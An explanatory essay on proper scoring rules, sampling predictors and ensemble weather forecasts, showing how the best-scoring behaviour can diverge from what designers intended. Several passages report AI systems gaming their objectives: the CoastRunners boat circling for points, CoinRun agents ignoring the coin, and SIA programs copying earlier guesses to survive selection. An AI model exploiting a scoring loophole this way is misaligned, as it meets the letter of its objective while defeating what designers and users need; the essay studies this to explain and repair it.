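# When a predictor's best-scoring behaviour is not the behaviour its designers wanted

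## Stated problems, best responses and intentions

A predictor is a person, a procedure or a trained computer model that says in advance how something will turn out. Weather services and bookmakers rely on predictors, and language models learn to write by predicting the next word. Comparing or training predictors requires a scoring rule, which turns each prediction and the event that followed it into a number, the score. Designers usually hope that the predictor with the best score will also behave as they wanted, but sometimes it doesn't. For instance, a predictor that answers with several sampled outcomes can sometimes score better by making the samples depend on one another, although its designers wanted independent draws. Such a predictor has correctly solved the problem it was given, which was not quite the one its designers had in mind.

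The *stated problem* is the formal task, which specifies the outputs the predictor may give, the information each output may depend on, and the rule that scores them. A forecaster might have to name a number between 0 and 1 every evening, using only that day's observations, and receive a penalty that depends on the number and on whether it rains the next day. If she could answer only yes or no, she would face a different problem, even with the same weather and data. The problem also depends on what information is permitted, so a weather service that asks for two forecasts of the same day has to specify whether the second may depend on the first.

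The *best response* is the behaviour with the best expected score on the stated problem, meaning the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the predictor gives each one. This definition relies on the predictor having beliefs, which is a less natural way to describe a program than a human forecaster. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that one can ascribe beliefs to an AI model. The *intended behaviour* is what the designers wanted the predictor to do, whether or not the score rewards it. Anyone who knows the scoring rule and the predictor's beliefs can in principle work out the best response. The intended behaviour is harder to pin down, because designers seldom write all of it out.

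### A forecast of rain

Meteorologists noticed early that the forecast with the best expected score might not be the one the score was meant to encourage. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters might end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the verification score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and proposed the squared error for probability forecasts.

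Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability q, and reports the number p. If it rains she pays (1 − p)². If it stays dry she pays p². Her expected penalty is

L(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). It is negative for reports below q and positive for reports above, so the penalty has a single minimum at p = q. Multiplying out the brackets gives the same result in a more telling form:

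L(p) = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the part of the expected penalty that comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather, and she can't reduce it by changing her report. The term (p − q)² is the penalty added when her report p differs from her belief q. If q = 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a report of certain rain raises it to 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. A designer who wants to learn her real opinion can therefore leave her to minimise her penalty.

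Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice those from the squared error for "rain" alone. In his example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would score 0.42 by answering 0.3 every time, and 0.44 by answering 0.2.

The score matches the intention because the distance is squared. Suppose the penalty were instead the plain distance between the forecaster's report and the outcome, an equally sensible-looking measure of error that equals 1 − p if it rains and p if it does not. With q = 0.7, her expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so she would do best by claiming certainty. The table compares the expected penalties for a forecaster with this belief; its last column is the penalty form of the logarithmic score, explained below.

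| Report p | Squared error | Absolute error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A similar problem exists for forecasts of a continuous quantity such as temperature. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) examines the "linear score", which is the probability density the forecaster placed on the value that occurred. If her true belief is a bell curve, she can expect a higher score from reporting a flat distribution that is centred on the peak and extends less than about 0.83 standard deviations to either side than from reporting that belief.

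### Proper scoring rules

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Her expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting the derivative q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) to zero again gives p = q. Unlike the squared error, the logarithmic score is minus infinity if she gives probability zero to something that then happens. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers train current large language models on the negative of this score, called cross-entropy loss.

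Both scores belong to a general class. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of someone who reports the distribution p and believes the distribution q, with higher scores better. A scoring rule is *proper* if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and every q,

so that no report beats the honest one, whatever the forecaster believes. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q. For penalties the inequality turns round. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents the penalty version as a game in which a player quotes a distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the player pays an amount that depends on both.

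There are infinitely many proper rules, and the same geometric construction describes them all. If the squared error is negated to make it a reward, an honest forecaster with belief q expects a reward of G(q) = −q(1 − q). The graph of G is a shallow U that falls from 0 at q = 0 to −0.25 at q = 0.5 and rises back to 0 at q = 1. If she believes q but reports p, her expected reward is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. The tangent to a U-shaped curve like this one lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so every dishonest report lowers her expected reward. For example, if she believes 0.7 but reports 1, she expects −0.30 instead of −0.21. Apart from technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex curve or surface in this way, and strictly proper when the curve or surface has no straight stretches. *Proper scoring rules for estimation*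 (2025) traces this result from McCarthy's 1956 treatment of finitely many outcomes to Gneiting and Raftery's complete version.

A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can leave a forecaster with no incentive to prefer an honest report. One example in Gneiting and Raftery is the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most probable occurs and 0 otherwise. This rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. But if she believes an event has probability 0.7, reporting 0.51 or 0.99 gives her the same expected score as reporting 0.7, so honesty is only one of many best responses.

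### What the agreement rests on

Even a strictly proper rule secures honest reports only under conditions that the derivation assumed. The first is that the stated problem let the forecaster report any probability from 0 to 1, so she could write down 0.7. A predictor that may only name an outcome or give a few samples cannot do this, and a score for samples needs a separate analysis.

The outcome also did not depend on the report, so the derivative treated q as a constant while p varied. This is reasonable for rain, because forecasts do not affect the weather, but less reasonable for a published forecast of share prices, because traders may act on it. Oesterheld and colleagues start from the point that the usual guarantee of honesty assumes predictions cannot influence outcomes.

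A further assumption is that each forecast is scored separately. The forecaster's penalty for Tuesday depended on Tuesday's report and Tuesday's weather, and her total was a plain sum. Meteorologists often convert scores into *skill scores*, which can unintentionally violate this assumption. A skill score divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain, by the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. Because the divisor depends on the weather, how much one day's penalty counts depends on how the whole set of days turned out. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, however, they cite a 1973 result by Murphy that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

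Last, the score has to be what the forecaster maximises. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), the classical theory implicitly assumes that the expert maximises expected utility and that the score is that utility. A bonus scheme can break this assumption. Suppose an employer pays a fixed bonus whenever a forecast's squared error is below 0.05. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and honestly reports 0.7 has an error of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, so she never gets the bonus. If she reports 0.8 instead, her error when it rains is 0.04, and she expects to get the bonus 70% of the time.

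Prizes work in much the same way. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York, where players give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The scoring rule was proper, but the players wanted to win. With a single prize for the winner, a player in second place who believes 55%, 45% and 0% may do better to submit 100%, 0% and 0% and hope for luck. MacKay, who was leading the first tournament with a few games to go, submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead.

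### Three different faults

When a trained system does something its designers did not want, there are three possible causes. The stated problem may be at fault, because its best response differs from the intended behaviour. Training may have stopped short of the best response. Or the system may generalise badly, behaving as intended on the inputs it was trained on but differently on new ones. These causes need different repairs. More thorough training helps a system that has fallen short of the best response, but makes things worse if the best response is the unwanted behaviour.

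The boat race CoastRunners is the best-known early example of a fault in the stated problem, though it involves a game-playing program and not a predictor. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained the program by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions earn reward. They assumed that the game's score would reflect finishing the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and ramming other boats. Its score averaged 20% above that of human players. OpenAI adds that circling scored more than any normal run of the course could have, so the fault lay in the stated problem, and better training would not have sent the boat to the finish line.

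Researchers call behaviour specification gaming when it meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute it to the task description rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a weaker algorithm may fail to find the loophole and end up closer to what the designers wanted. A flaw in the task description can therefore stay hidden for years, until a better algorithm exploits it.

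A stated problem with no such fault can be called *outer aligned at optimum*. The essay *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* takes its definition of the term from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Every model that performs optimally by the loss function, the penalty used in training, must be aligned with our goals. The zero-one score fails this strong condition if the goal is to learn the forecaster's probabilities, because someone who believes 0.7 can report 0.99 and still score optimally.

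Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example of a system that falls short of its best response in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Half of the cases belong to class 0 and have a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. They fit a logistic regression, a simple model whose probabilities must follow a smooth S-shaped curve in x, by minimising the logarithmic penalty. No such curve can make the two jumps, so the best available one slopes through the middle region and gives probabilities other than one half where one half is correct. The true probabilities would have earned a better score, because the score is strictly proper, but the model could not represent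 them.

A predictor can miss the true probabilities because its model is restricted. It can also miss them because training stops before reaching the best setting the model allows. Systems can miss the true probabilities in different ways. Błasiok and colleagues note that many recent neural networks are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but are typically far from the true probability for each individual case.

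Faults of generalisation show up only when the inputs change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained programs on CoinRun, a game where the player crosses an obstacle-filled level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the programs still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from a loss of ability, in which a program dies or gets stuck. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure to pursue it.

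CoinRun also shows that whether a failure counts as a bad stated problem or bad generalisation depends on which cases the stated problem covers. Running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward when the coin is at the far right, so both are best responses if the stated problem covers only those levels. If it covers levels with the coin anywhere, only fetching the coin is a best response. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* makes the general point that optimal performance is undefined until one specifies a data distribution as well as a loss function. Specifying both is easy enough for a chess program, because code can check who won. It is much harder for a language model trained on a finite amount of internet text, because users can type prompts unlike anything in that text, and someone has to decide what the right prediction would have been.

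## A predictor that answers with samples and correlates them

A *sampling predictor* answers with one or more possible outcomes instead of a probability. If rain has probability 0.7, its designers want it to answer "rain" on 70% of such days and "dry" on the rest. Whether doing so improves its score depends on how they score the answers and on what each answer can be based on.

AI safety researchers ran into this problem while studying logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that almost all formal theories of intelligence assume an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. A real computer has limited time, so it must guess at many of those consequences.

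Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, had earlier tried an algorithm called SIA. Its model was Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts a sequence by favouring short programs that reproduce the sequence so far. SIA predicts the output of a computer program E, which prints an endless string of 0s and 1s, and it has to guess each bit long before it could have run E that far. Meanwhile it runs E slowly in the background, so it knows some of the early bits. Whenever E prints another bit, SIA looks for a new program to do its guessing:

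1. It draws a random program, with short programs likelier than long ones, and a random time allowance.
2. It runs that program and compares the answers with every bit of E known so far.
3. If a single bit differs, it discards the program and returns to step 1.
4. If all the bits match, it uses the program's answers as its guesses until E prints again.

The programs can make random choices, so each has some probability of matching the whole record in one run. The higher that probability is, the more often SIA uses the program, so the probability is in effect the program's score.

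When the bits are unrelated, this score favours a program that outputs 1s at random, about as often as they occur. Suppose nine known bits follow no pattern that a fast program could find, and three of them are 1s. A program that outputs 1 with probability 1/3 matches all nine with probability (1/3)³(2/3)⁶, about 0.0033. A program that tosses a fair coin matches them with probability 0.0020, and one that always outputs 0 can't match them.

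Garrabrant wanted a predictor to learn such probabilities for itself. An earlier post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* tests this with sentences of the form "the first digit of the nth Ackermann number is 1". The Ackermann numbers begin with 1 and 4, and the next is far too large to write out. When n is a power of 10, the sentence is always true. Otherwise there seems to be no quick way to find the first digit, so a good predictor should use Benford's law and give the sentence a probability of about 30%. According to Garrabrant, SIA does this if only these sentences count, but probably fails when they are mixed with others.

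### Copying an earlier guess

A month later Garrabrant described the failure with a specially built E. It uses a function f whose value f(n), either 0 or 1, takes about 2ⁿ steps to compute. No faster method does better than assigning probability 1/3 to f(n) being 1. Bit 1000 of E is f(1000). Bit 7 is 1 if f(7) and f(1000) differ, and 0 if they agree. Bits 9 and 10,000 form a similar pair, and the pattern continues for higher powers of ten. A program gets about n² steps to guess bit n.

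At bit 7 a program has 49 steps, which is too few to compute f(7), let alone f(1000). Two such coins differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the program should output 1 with probability 4/9. At bit 1000 it has a million steps, which is easily enough to compute f(7) but not f(1000), so the right probability for bit 1000 is 1/3.

The programs that survive SIA's selection behave differently. Suppose f(7) turns out to be 0. Bits 7 and 1000 must then be equal, so a program that answers them differently has certainly made a mistake. When it answers bit 1000, it can no longer change its answer to bit 7, so it should copy that answer. If the answer was right, the copy is right too. If it was wrong, SIA will discard the program once E prints bit 7, whatever the program outputs at bit 1000. When f(7) is 1, the program should output the opposite of its answer to bit 7. Programs that follow this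 policy output 1 at bit 1000 with probability 4/9 or 5/9, although the correct probability is 1/3.

For each pair, an honest program has to guess correctly twice and a copying program only once. This makes the copying program 3 times as likely to survive a pair whose later bit is 1, and 1.5 times as likely to survive one whose later bit is 0. Over nine pairs, three of which have a later bit of 1, it is about 300 times as likely to survive.

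The earlier guess gives no evidence about f(1000), because the program made it without knowing either value. Garrabrant thought that a predictor in this position ought to revise its earlier answer, but that since SIA does not allow this, the next best option for its score is to adjust the later one. A commenter on Garrabrant's first post about SIA worked through a similar case and called the behaviour "the optimal response to the problem as given to SIA", though not what the researchers wanted. Garrabrant conceded in the same discussion that he had no proof that SIA fails the original test. His argument applies to strings that contain suitably linked questions.

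### One sample

Weather forecasts show the same effect more simply. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. She must answer "rain" or "dry", and gets one point if she is right. If she samples from her belief, answering "rain" at random 70% of the time, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she always answers "rain", it is 0.70. Her expected score rises the more often she answers "rain", just as a report of certainty scored best under absolute error.

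SIA's all-or-nothing rule prevents this particular failure because the first 1 permanently eliminates a program that always outputs 0. The forecaster, by contrast, only misses a point on each dry day.

No other score for a single sample would make her sample honestly. Her expected score from sampling is a weighted average of her expected scores from "rain" and from "dry". That average can't beat the better of the two, so sampling is a best response only when they tie. The difference between them is linear in her belief, so they tie at no more than one belief unless they tie at every belief, in which case her answer never affects her score. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), calls such scores trivial and shows that no other single-sample score rewards the right distribution.

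### Two samples

Meteorologists call a set of sampled forecasts of the same event an *ensemble*, and each forecast in it a *member*. Ferro lists a useful score for two-member ensembles that forecast yes-or-no events. It gives a penalty of 1 if both members are wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the forecaster believes that rain has probability q, and draws two members independently, each "rain" with probability p. Both are wrong if it rains after two answers of "dry", or stays dry after two answers of "rain". Her expected penalty is

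q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is the expected squared error from the earlier forecast of rain, so she again does best with p = q.

But if she can choose the two answers together, she can answer "rain" once and "dry" once every day. One of them is always right, so she is never penalized, and her forecasts carry no information about the weather.

Forecasts of a number, such as a temperature, need a score that takes distance into account. Meteorologists commonly use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, a penalty for which lower is better. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and let y be the outcome that occurs. Then

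CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the squared errors on every question of the form "will the outcome be at most x?" An equivalent formula is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F and E stands for the average over draws. The first part is the typical distance between a draw and the outcome. The part subtracted from it is credit for spread, without which an uncertain forecaster would do best to name a single value. The CRPS of a full distribution is strictly proper.

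A pair of samples x₁ and x₂ lets a scorer estimate both parts. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, gives the *adjusted* sample form, which for two members is

(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2.

By the triangle inequality, going from x₁ to x₂ by way of y is never shorter than going directly:

|x₁ − x₂| ≤ |x₁ − y| + |y − x₂|.

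The two sides are equal exactly when y lies between x₁ and x₂, so the penalty is zero when the pair brackets the outcome and positive otherwise. If y lies a distance d above the higher member, its distances to the members are d and d + |x₁ − x₂|, so the penalty is d. The adjusted score measures how far the outcome falls outside the pair and adds no penalty for a wider pair.

Suppose the outcome follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two independent draws from it are 2/√π ≈ 1.128 apart on average, so honest independent samples have an expected penalty of 1.128 − 0.564 = 0.564.

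A predictor can do better by drawing x₁ from the standard normal distribution and setting x₂ = −x₁. Both samples still follow that distribution, so their average distance from the outcome is unchanged. But the distance between them is now 2|x₁|, which averages 1.596, and the expected penalty falls to 1.128 − 0.798 = 0.330. Someone who checked the first and second samples from many days separately would find nothing wrong with either set.

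Mirroring gives the lowest expected penalty possible while each sample keeps the right distribution. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the samples can't exceed |x₁| + |x₂|, which also averages 1.596. Weaker negative correlation lowers the penalty less. If the two samples are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected penalty is (2 − √(1 − ρ))/√π, which is 0.437 at ρ = −0.5 and rises to 0.729 at ρ = 0.5.

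The predictor can gain more by abandoning the right distribution. If it always answers −1 and +1, the expected penalty is 0.167. If it always answers −3 and +3, the outcome falls outside that range only about once in 370 times, and the expected penalty is 0.0008. Widening the pair always lowers the expected penalty but never to zero, because a bell curve has no end, so no finite pair is best. For a quantity with known limits, such as a percentage, the pair 0 and 100 would have zero penalty every time.

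### A pair as a summary

The older, unadjusted score subtracts |x₁ − x₂|/4 instead of |x₁ − x₂|/2. It scores the two members as a complete forecast that gives each a probability of one half. Two draws from that forecast are the same half the time, so their average distance is |x₁ − x₂|/2, which halves the credit for spread.

With this form, the penalty is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the pair, plus a quarter of the pair's width. Raising the upper member by a small amount always adds a quarter of that amount to the penalty, and subtracts the full amount whenever the outcome lies higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the outcome has more than a one-in-four chance of lying above the upper member. The best upper member is the value that the outcome exceeds a quarter of the time, and the best lower member is the value that the outcome falls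 below a quarter of the time. For the standard normal, these quartiles are +0.674 and −0.674.

| Pair of samples | Chance of bracketing the outcome | Adjusted penalty | Unadjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent honest draws | 33% | 0.564 | 0.846 |
| Mirrored draws | 50% | 0.330 | 0.729 |
| Always −0.674 and +0.674 | 50% | 0.298 | 0.636 |
| Always −1 and +1 | 68% | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Always −3 and +3 | 99.7% | 0.0008 | 1.501 |

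For larger ensembles, Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that an ensemble of m members scores best on average under the unadjusted CRPS when its members sit at the 1/(2m), 3/(2m), 5/(2m) and so on quantiles of the outcome's distribution. For five members, these are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% points.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designers wanted the ensemble for. An evenly spaced set of quantiles summarizes a distribution well, arguably better than a handful of random draws. *Ensemble forecasts*, from the documentation of the forecast evaluation library scoringrules, explains that the library treats an ensemble as a complete distribution by default, because people who have to act on a forecast generally have only the members to work from. It also mentions the drawback that this reading gives zero probability to any outcome above the highest member.

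The unadjusted form is worse for designers who want random samples, because it discourages honesty even when the members are independent. Ferro finds that if the outcome is standard normal and a forecaster draws two members from a normal distribution centred on zero, she does best with a standard deviation of 0.38. Her expected penalty is then 0.746, compared with 0.846 if she uses the true standard deviation of 1, but she looks much more confident than she is. The best standard deviation is 0.63 with four members and 0.79 with eight.

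### Why independence restores honesty

The adjusted form removes this bias when both members are drawn independently from a distribution p. For any outcome y, the average of (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 is E|X − y|, and the average of |x₁ − x₂|/2 is ½E|X − X′|, so the expected adjusted penalty is exactly the CRPS of p. The CRPS is strictly proper, so a forecaster who believes q does best by setting p = q.

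This version uses the same scoring formula that rewarded the mirrored pair and the pair at −3 and +3, but the best response is different because the forecaster has less control over the numbers. Earlier, she could choose the two numbers jointly, by any method she liked. Now she chooses only a distribution, and the two numbers are drawn from it at random.

A score is *fair* if, for every true distribution q, the expected score of independent draws from p is best when p = q. This definition assumes that the forecaster samples, and Ferro explains why it has to. A forecaster can use her beliefs to calculate the expected score of any set of fixed values, then issue the best set instead of sampling. No score can make her prefer a random sample to the best fixed values. If something else obliges her to sample, a fair score gives her a reason to sample from the right distribution.

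The members must also have the same distribution. The fixed numbers −1 and +1 are technically independent, since knowing one gives you no new information about the other, but they have different distributions. If the predictor tosses a coin to decide which to give first, both members have the same distribution, but they become completely dependent.

Roberts measures how much dependence between members changes the score. Let Δ be the average distance between the actual members, minus the average distance between independent draws from the same distribution. Dependence lowers the expected penalty by Δ/2 with the adjustment and by Δ(N − 1)/(2N) without it, where N is the number of members. For a pair, the unadjusted reduction is Δ/4. The mirrored draws have a Δ of 0.467, so the adjusted penalty falls by 0.234 and the unadjusted one by 0.117. For pairs, the adjustment that makes the score fair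 for independent draws also doubles the reward for spreading the two members apart.

### Dependence the forecaster does not control

The members of some ensembles depend on one another for reasons the forecaster did not choose, and a designer might want a score that allows for this dependence. Ferro examined ensembles in which every member has the same distribution p and the order of the members carries no information. He called a score fair for these ensembles if its expected value is best when p matches the distribution of the outcome. Fair scores exist only for some forms of dependence.

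One favourable case is a yes-or-no forecast whose members have a known correlation c that does not change with p. Ferro starts from the squared error of the proportion of "yes" members and subtracts a correction when the members differ. On average, the correction exactly cancels the part of the squared error caused by the members' randomness. The expected penalty is then the same as for an honestly reported probability, and it is lowest at p = q.

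For two members, the correction when they disagree is (1 + c)/(4(1 − c)). With c = 0 it is 1/4, which cancels the squared error of a split pair and gives back the rule that penalises only pairs in which both members are wrong. With c = 0.5 the correction is 3/4, so a split pair scores −0.5, while two correct answers score 0 (lower scores are better). A forecaster who could choose how often her members disagree would therefore make them disagree every time, but the correction is fair as long as the correlation stays at 0.5, because then she can't choose.

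Ferro also gives a case with no useful fair score. Two members each answer "yes" with probability p, and both do so with probability pᶜ, where c is now a fixed exponent greater than 1. Independence corresponds to c = 2. If c = 1.5 and p = 0.25, both answer "yes" 12.5% of the time instead of 6.25%. For a score to be fair, the slope of the expected score must be zero at p = q for every q. At that point, the slope is a constant plus multiples of q, qᶜ⁻¹ and qᶜ. Unless c = 2, the four powers are all different and can't cancel, so every coefficient must be zero and the score doesn't depend on the forecast. When c = 2, q and qᶜ⁻¹ are the same, so their terms can cancel and the score can depend on the answers.

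No useful score is therefore fair for every kind of dependence. A scorer has to know the dependence in advance, and Ferro observes that forecasters rarely state it. Estimating the correlation from the ensemble being evaluated makes the score unfair. He advises choosing the score according to how people will use the ensemble. If they are likely to treat its members as independent draws, it makes sense to score them that way.

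### Three repairs

The most direct fix is to make the samples independent. A designer can run the same procedure once for each sample, with fresh random numbers and no access to the other samples or to its own place in the order. The procedure then can't produce the mirrored pair, because the run that produces x₂ has no access to x₁. It also can't produce the pair −3 and +3, because assigning a different number to each sample would require access to the sample's place in the order.

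Enforcing independence is harder in SIA, where a single program answers all the questions. A program can correlate its answers without a record of its earlier output. As the commenter on Garrabrant's post noted, it can store guesses in its own code, which makes it somewhat longer, and use them whenever a related question comes up.

A follow-up post, *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)*, says the programs have an incentive to "double down on past mistakes". It proposes judging them only on a very sparse set of questions. The gaps between these questions are long enough for a program to compute the correct answers to all the previous ones before it faces the next, so it no longer needs its old guesses. The set must also be unpredictable, since a program that could recognise the unjudged questions could give any answer to them without penalty. The draft marks one step of its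 proof as wrong. Another post in the series, *Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, combines only probabilities computed with equal resources, so that the predictor need not stay consistent with its "past dumber self". Its author did not know how well this would work.

A second repair is to ask the predictor for its probability distribution and score that directly with a proper scoring rule. A separate random-number generator then draws any samples people need. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) describes this arrangement for a system that imitates a person who answers questions with a number. The system gives the mean and variance of a bell curve, is trained to make the person's actual answers probable under that curve, and then draws its own answer from it. The predictor can't correlate the samples, because it does not choose them.

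The drawback is that the predictor must be able to write its distribution down. If it can only report a bell curve, it preserves only the mean and variance, so an imitator of someone who always answers either 10 or 20 will often answer 15. For long or complicated answers, the difficulty is computational. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, warns that even if a program can imitate a person efficiently, there may be no efficient program that produces a distribution that provably gives the person's answers high probability. Research on logical uncertainty also moved to stated probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines them over time.

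The remaining option is to ask for more samples, which works fairly well with the unadjusted CRPS. According to scoringrules, the expected penalty for M independent draws exceeds the true CRPS by 1/(2M) times the average distance between two draws. For the standard normal, the excess is 0.282 with two samples and 0.0056 with a hundred, so the incentive to narrow the distribution weakens as samples are added. The best fixed ensemble also becomes a finer set of quantiles, which most users would be happy to have.

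With the adjusted form, more samples reduce the gain from dependence but don't remove it. By the library's formula for the fair CRPS in terms of ranked members, a predictor that can choose its M values jointly does best by placing the lowest as low as possible, the highest as high as possible, and the rest at evenly spaced quantiles in between. With five members, those quantiles are the two quartiles and the median. For a standard normal outcome, the expected penalty can then get arbitrarily close to 0 with two members, 0.266 with three, 0.414 with five and 0.505 with eleven, while honest independent draws score 0.564 however many there are. The middle members of an eleven-member ensemble would describe the distribution quite accurately, but a user who took the highest and lowest for plausible extremes would be badly misled.

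## Weather models trained on scores for samples

Weather services have begun to train neural networks directly on scores for samples. They usually use only a few members, because each extra member requires more memory and computing time. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to lower the average penalty. If the network can make its members depend on one another, and doing so lowers the penalty, training will tend to produce dependent members even though nobody asked for them.

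Roberts, a researcher at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), demonstrated this in *post-processing*, the correction of finished forecasts. Physics-based models of the atmosphere make systematic errors, such as forecasting a region too warm year after year, and the spread of their ensembles can be too narrow or too wide. A post-processing method compares old forecasts with the weather that followed and uses the comparison to correct new ones.

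### Correcting a forecast that needs no correction

Roberts began with an idealised case. Each occasion has a predictable part s, which the outcome y and all the ensemble members share. The outcome and the members then each add random noise of their own:

xₖ = s + nₖ and y = s + e.

In the main example, s, e and every nₖ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The members and the outcome come from the same distribution, so no correction is needed.

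The correction is a simple one called member-by-member calibration. According to Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues (2023), in *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers*, the Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium runs it operationally. It replaces each member xₖ with

a + b x̄ + c(xₖ − x̄),

where x̄ is the average of the members, or *ensemble mean*. The number a removes a constant bias, b stretches or shrinks the ensemble mean, and c does the same to each member's distance from that mean. Setting a = 0 and b = c = 1 leaves the forecast alone.

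Roberts calculated the values that minimise the expected adjusted CRPS, the version that is fair for independent draws. With three members they are a = 0, b = 0.75 and c = 2.37, and the expected penalty falls from 0.564 to 0.446. This can't be a real gain in skill, because a forecaster who knew s exactly and reported the correct bell curve around it would score 0.564, and no other distribution based on s would score better, since the CRPS is strictly proper.

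Roberts measured the damage with the *spread-error ratio*, which divides the typical distance of the ensemble members from their mean (the spread) by the typical distance of that mean from the outcome (the error). If the N members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ², the squared error averages σ² + σ²/N, where the first term comes from the outcome and the second from the ensemble mean. Multiplying the squared error by N/(N + 1) therefore makes the ratio 1 for a reliable ensemble of any size. A ratio above 1 means the ensemble exaggerates the uncertainty, and a ratio below 1 means it is overconfident.

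The recalibrated three-member ensemble has a ratio of 2.45. The table gives the results for larger ensembles. Its last two columns compare the variance of the members across all occasions with the variance of the outcomes.

| Members | Adjusted CRPS after recalibration | Spread-error ratio | Variance relative to outcomes | The same, after minimising the unadjusted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.446 | 2.45 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
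| 10 | 0.556 | 1.24 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.564 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

When one divides Roberts's formula for the spread by the one for the error, the variances of signal and noise cancel and leave

√[N(N + 1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2))].

The exaggeration therefore depends only on the number of members. Roberts also got the same ratios with raw ensembles that were too narrow, with noise half as large as it should have been. With two members the formula divides by zero, because widening a pair always lowers the adjusted penalty.

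### How the ensemble mean couples the members

The raw members are independent given s, but recalibration makes them dependent because every corrected member contains x̄, which includes the noise from all the raw members.

If the first of three members draws a large positive noise value, the ensemble mean rises, leaving the other two further below it. Multiplying each member's distance from the mean by 2.37 then pushes those two further down and the first further up. Calculating from Roberts's formulas gives a correlation of −0.43 between any two of the three corrected members, for a given s. Three interchangeable members can't have a correlation below −0.5, so this is close to the three-member equivalent of the mirrored pair. If b and c were equal, the shared mean would cancel out and the members would be independent again.

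With ten members the correlation is only about −0.05, because the average of many independent noises is close to zero and a large ensemble therefore has little shared noise to exploit. Applying settings learned from a small ensemble to a large one makes the forecast worse. If a weather service chose b and c on three members and then corrected an ensemble of a hundred, the expected penalty would be 0.717, compared with 0.564 for the uncorrected forecast.

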